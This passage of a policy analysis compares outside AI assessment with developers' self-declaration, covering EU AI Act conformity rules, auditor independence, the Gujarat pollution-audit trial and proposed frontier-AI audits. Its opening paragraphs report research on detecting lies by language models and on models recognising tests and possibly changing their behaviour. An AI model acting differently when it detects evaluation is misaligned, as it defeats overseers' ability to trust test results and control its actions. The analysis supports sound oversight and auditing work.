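How much testers lose by staying outside the model depends on what they want to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the auditors' access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make, and their computing capacity. When the auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and capacity helped more than access to the internals. This is encouraging for QuantPi's bias tests, but the audited models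 were small classifiers trained on artificial data, far simpler than an investment assistant.

The results were different for deception. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to a single internal layer was crucial for detecting lies by large language models, while extra questions and capacity helped only modestly.

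Altering inputs also works better for some properties than others. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that must reject applicants without a PhD. A tester can try every possible education level, but there is no similar set of values to try for whether an adviser could explain a recommendation clearly to a client, another of the untested risks on Unique's list.

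Testers also cannot try every possible input. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, concludes that failure rates measured from outputs are lower bounds on the true rate, because some faults never become visible in the outputs. Hidden faults are a good reason for caution, but the measured rate is not always a lower bound, because an automated judge can also raise it by marking good answers as failures.

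More troublingly, a model may recognise that it is being tested. If a car braked harder whenever it detected the inspector's track, even accurate measurements there would not show how it brakes on the road. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model which detects an evaluation may change its behaviour and so invalidate the result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished internally, at least moderately, between test questions and real use.

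It is less clear how often this affects results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes evidence on both sides. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests, but other researchers found that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. The second finding is only partly reassuring, since a model might recognise a test without saying so.

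This is probably a minor worry for a tool like Unique's assistant, because there is little reason to expect it to look up a fund's fees more carefully for a tester than for an adviser. The worry matters much more for an agent that can delete files or spend money, where the tester wants to know what it will do when nobody is checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that answering such high-stakes questions may require access to a model's internals. Outside testers of the most advanced models often get only the outputs, and the developer decides whether they see more.

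## Whether outside assessors are more reliable than self-declaration

A developer can test its own AI system well, but it also has reasons to choose easy questions, stop after a flattering result and withhold bad scores. A buyer who sees only the developer's declaration can't tell whether it did any of these things. An outside assessor is supposed to solve this problem, but EU law requires one for only some of the AI systems it regulates most strictly.

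### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The others fall into eight areas listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Article 43*, part of its online guide to the Act, gives the rule for each group.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
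|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice | The provider alone |
| Safety components of regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires |

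Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them can presume it meets the legal requirements they cover. The Commission can also issue substitutes, called common specifications.

Under *Annex VI*, a provider that assesses itself verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. No outsider has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale. Authorities can demand it afterwards and fine a provider that broke the rules, so a company that lies in its declaration takes some legal risk.

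In the preamble to the Act (the European Commission's *Recital 125*), lawmakers restrict outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", citing the limited experience of existing product certifiers and the different risks of AI. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

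The Stepstone recruitment system that QuantPi helped to assess would probably fall under the high-risk category for employment, which would let its provider complete the legal procedure alone. No notified body would be involved, so Lukas Bieringer's point about evidence that must hold up before one wouldn't apply, although a customer or a court might still ask for the same evidence.

When the law requires a notified body, the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires that body to examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. The body can get full access to the training and test data if necessary, and must run adequate tests of its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can also see the trained model's parameters, but only after other reasonable means of checking have failed. After certification, it carries out periodic audits and may test the system again.

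None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

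The Omnibus also confirms that a product doesn't need a notified body merely because it contains high-risk AI. If the law covering the product lets the manufacturer do its own assessment by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option, as long as it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

International promises are even looser. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), accepts that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. But the signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign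 Macron's Paris Call*. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. A signatory that considers outside testing inappropriate for its own model could skip it without clearly breaking its promise.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

When a certifier such as BABL AI builds an audit on QuantPi's measurements, the buyer gets a second opinion, but it may rest on the same measurements the developer used. If a developer tunes its assistant with PiCrystal and the auditor then relies on PiCrystal's scores, both will miss any fault the software fails to detect. An auditor who finds clients through QuantPi's platform also has some reason not to dispute QuantPi's scores. The auditor would reduce both problems by writing some of the test questions independently and marking a sample of answers by hand.

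QuantPi is an outside assessor when it runs the test, as it did for Unique, but a company that uses QuantPi's software to test its own system is still assessing itself.

Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, its competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI, and the body may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. A firm that certified a system after selling its developer the tools to improve it would probably struggle to meet these conditions.

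However, the provider can usually choose any notified body, and the body can still do the assessment if the provider pays it. The provider must declare that it hasn't applied to another body for the same assessment. This stops it from applying to several bodies at once, but it can still apply first to the one it expects to be most lenient.

The best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a different system for two years. Auditors in this group were randomly assigned to factories and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians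 repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot). Repeat measurements showed that the true share was 59 percent, so at least 52 percent of factories had received a false pass. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

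All of these auditors were outsiders, yet many of their reports under the old arrangement were unreliable. The trial is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the third step, in which assessors are credible just because they work for a different company. It supports the narrower claim that outsiders report more honestly when the company they assess doesn't control their income and somebody checks their work. The trial had no group of factories that reported their own emissions, so it can't show whether even the old audits were better than self-declaration.

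Assessors of AI systems should have much the same incentive to please a paying client, but the remedy may not work as well. Particulates have a legal limit and a standard measurement method, so a second technician can show that the first was wrong. But two honest assessors of an AI investment assistant could choose different questions and thresholds and reach opposite verdicts. The researchers also changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

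AI is in one respect easier to check than a chimney, because an overseer can rerun saved questions on the same version of a model, whereas smoke changes from day to day. The overseer would have to allow for some random variation in the model's answers. PiCrystal's reusable scenarios would suit such rechecks well. Even occasional rechecks would put a dishonest assessor at serious risk of being caught. If an overseer rechecks one assessment in five at random, an assessor who falsifies ten has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, chance that none of them is rechecked.

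The Omnibus moves slightly closer to the Gujarat design. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the law requires outside assessment, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, becomes responsible for that assessment. The same applies to certain systems inside very large online platforms. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the job if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly but no longer selects it. These rules cover few systems, since most Annex III systems need no outside assessment.

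### Two proposals for assessing AI

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues distinguish assurance from audit in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). An audit, as they define it, judges a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, to find failures to comply. Assurance also examines the process that produced the system, can begin during development, and aims to help developers improve the system. By these definitions, QuantPi's test of Unique's assistant covered only the outcomes.

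Their prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should answer for each stage of the work, from deciding whether AI is needed to monitoring it in use. An interview protocol supplies questions for each of those people. The assessor then collects data, code and documents, and uses a maturity matrix to grade both process and outcomes on four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". A report template turns the grades into an overall rating and recommendations. One possible rating is that the assessor had inadequate access to perform the evaluation, which prevents a company from using an uninformative report to hide a weak system.

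Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, where they interviewed seven people, including three end-users. They also presented the framework to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound, usable and able to find problems specific to each system, and that assessors need flexibility and should choose their timing carefully.

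This is useful evidence that an outsider can carry out such an assessment, but it is little evidence of how reliable the assessment is. Members of the research team applied their own framework, and nobody compared their findings with those of the organisations' own staff. The private firm had already withdrawn the document tool, so a poor grade would have done it little harm. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a proper test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over several years.

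An assessor who recommends changes and returns to check them is more useful to a developer but less independent, because they are partly reviewing the results of their own advice. The consultancy rule for notified bodies exists to prevent something very similar.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Auditors would verify the companies' safety claims and examine whole organisations, including systems used only internally. They would need access to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff and information about how the company uses its computing power, in proportion to the scope of the audit.

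Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, graded by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the technology and organisation needed for the top two levels don't exist yet.

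Their conditions for independence go further than Article 31. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Anyone moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new role. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, the weakness the Gujarat trial exposed. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test or assess technology, so some of them could gain from greater demand for audits. But the recommendations would also make that work harder and open it to more scrutiny.

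### Objections to outside assessment

The most obvious objections to outside assessment are cost and delay. The test of Unique's assistant took about two working weeks of staff time and still left most of the listed risks untested. A developer that changes its model every month can't wait for a full assessment each time. The Act reduces this burden by requiring a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and a notified body can approve smaller changes with a supplement to the certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests combining occasional deep reviews with continuous automated checks. This would suit software like QuantPi's, though somebody would still have to decide which changes matter.

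Companies also worry about confidential data. An assessor of a bank's AI assistant may need to see client records, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Financial auditors and security testers already handle similar material under strict terms, and the Act binds notified bodies to professional secrecy. Especially sensitive files can stay on the developer's premises. But a report that only the developer may read does nothing to reassure buyers, so a public summary of the scope, method and main scores would be a reasonable compromise.

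The shortage of competent assessors is harder to solve. Independence is of little use if the assessor can't find the faults. The figures below are invented to show how much depends on the assessor's skill. They assume 100 systems, of which 70 are sound and 30 have a serious fault.

| Assessor | Sound systems passed | Faulty systems passed | Share of passes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 70 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 74% |
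| Independent and skilled | 66 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 92% |
| Independent and unskilled | 56 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 79% |

A certificate from an unskilled outside assessor is hardly more informative than the developer's own declaration, and the assessor also fails 14 sound systems. A buyer who assumes that independent assessors are reliable would be better off reading a detailed report from a competent developer.

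Many firms sell AI assurance, but that doesn't show they do it well. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), but also identified quality and skills as problems and proposed steps towards professional certification. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. In the EU, bodies that already certify products may for now assess the AI inside those products, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. These bodies know product safety well, but experience with lifts or medical devices doesn't automatically prepare them to judge a language model.

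Assessors also need agreed standards to test against, and lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because those standards were late. If harmonised standards and common specifications are still missing when the duties begin, every new high-risk biometric system will need assessment by a notified body, even though that body will have no agreed standard to judge it by. Vague requirements also make leniency harder to detect, because an assessor who wants to keep a client can defend a generous threshold. It would help to publish the threshold before the test and to report the scores, so that a cautious bank could apply a stricter threshold.

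Even an accurate certificate can mislead customers, because it covers one version of a system for stated uses and they may read it as approval of everything the company sells. The risk is greater when the certificate covers only procedures, as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each audit finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A certificate that expires with the next major model update would be much more useful to buyers, though less attractive for companies to advertise.

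### Where self-assessment is enough

Developers have advantages as testers because they can see inside the system, know where it has failed before, and can test it every day at little extra cost. An outsider who arrives shortly before launch will usually find faults later, when they are more expensive to fix. For most AI tools that companies use, such as software that sorts internal documents or drafts meeting notes, an outside assessment would probably cost more than the errors it prevented.

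Asking who suffers when a system fails can help decide whether it needs an outside assessor. If the private firm's document tool mislabels files, the firm loses time and money, so it has good reason to test the tool honestly. If the housing tool ranks an eligible family too low, the family may lose a home the agency would have given it. The family did not choose the test, can't read the results and can't switch to another supplier. An independent check is therefore much more useful for the housing tool, even if it takes several weeks.

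The EU Act follows this reasoning only in part. It leaves everyday office tools largely alone, but it also lets providers assess their own systems for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, where most of the harm would fall on applicants. The Commission has the power to extend outside assessment and could start with those areas. Until there are enough competent notified bodies, random rechecks of providers' own assessments would be cheaper, and such rechecks were one of the features that made auditors in Gujarat report more honestly.
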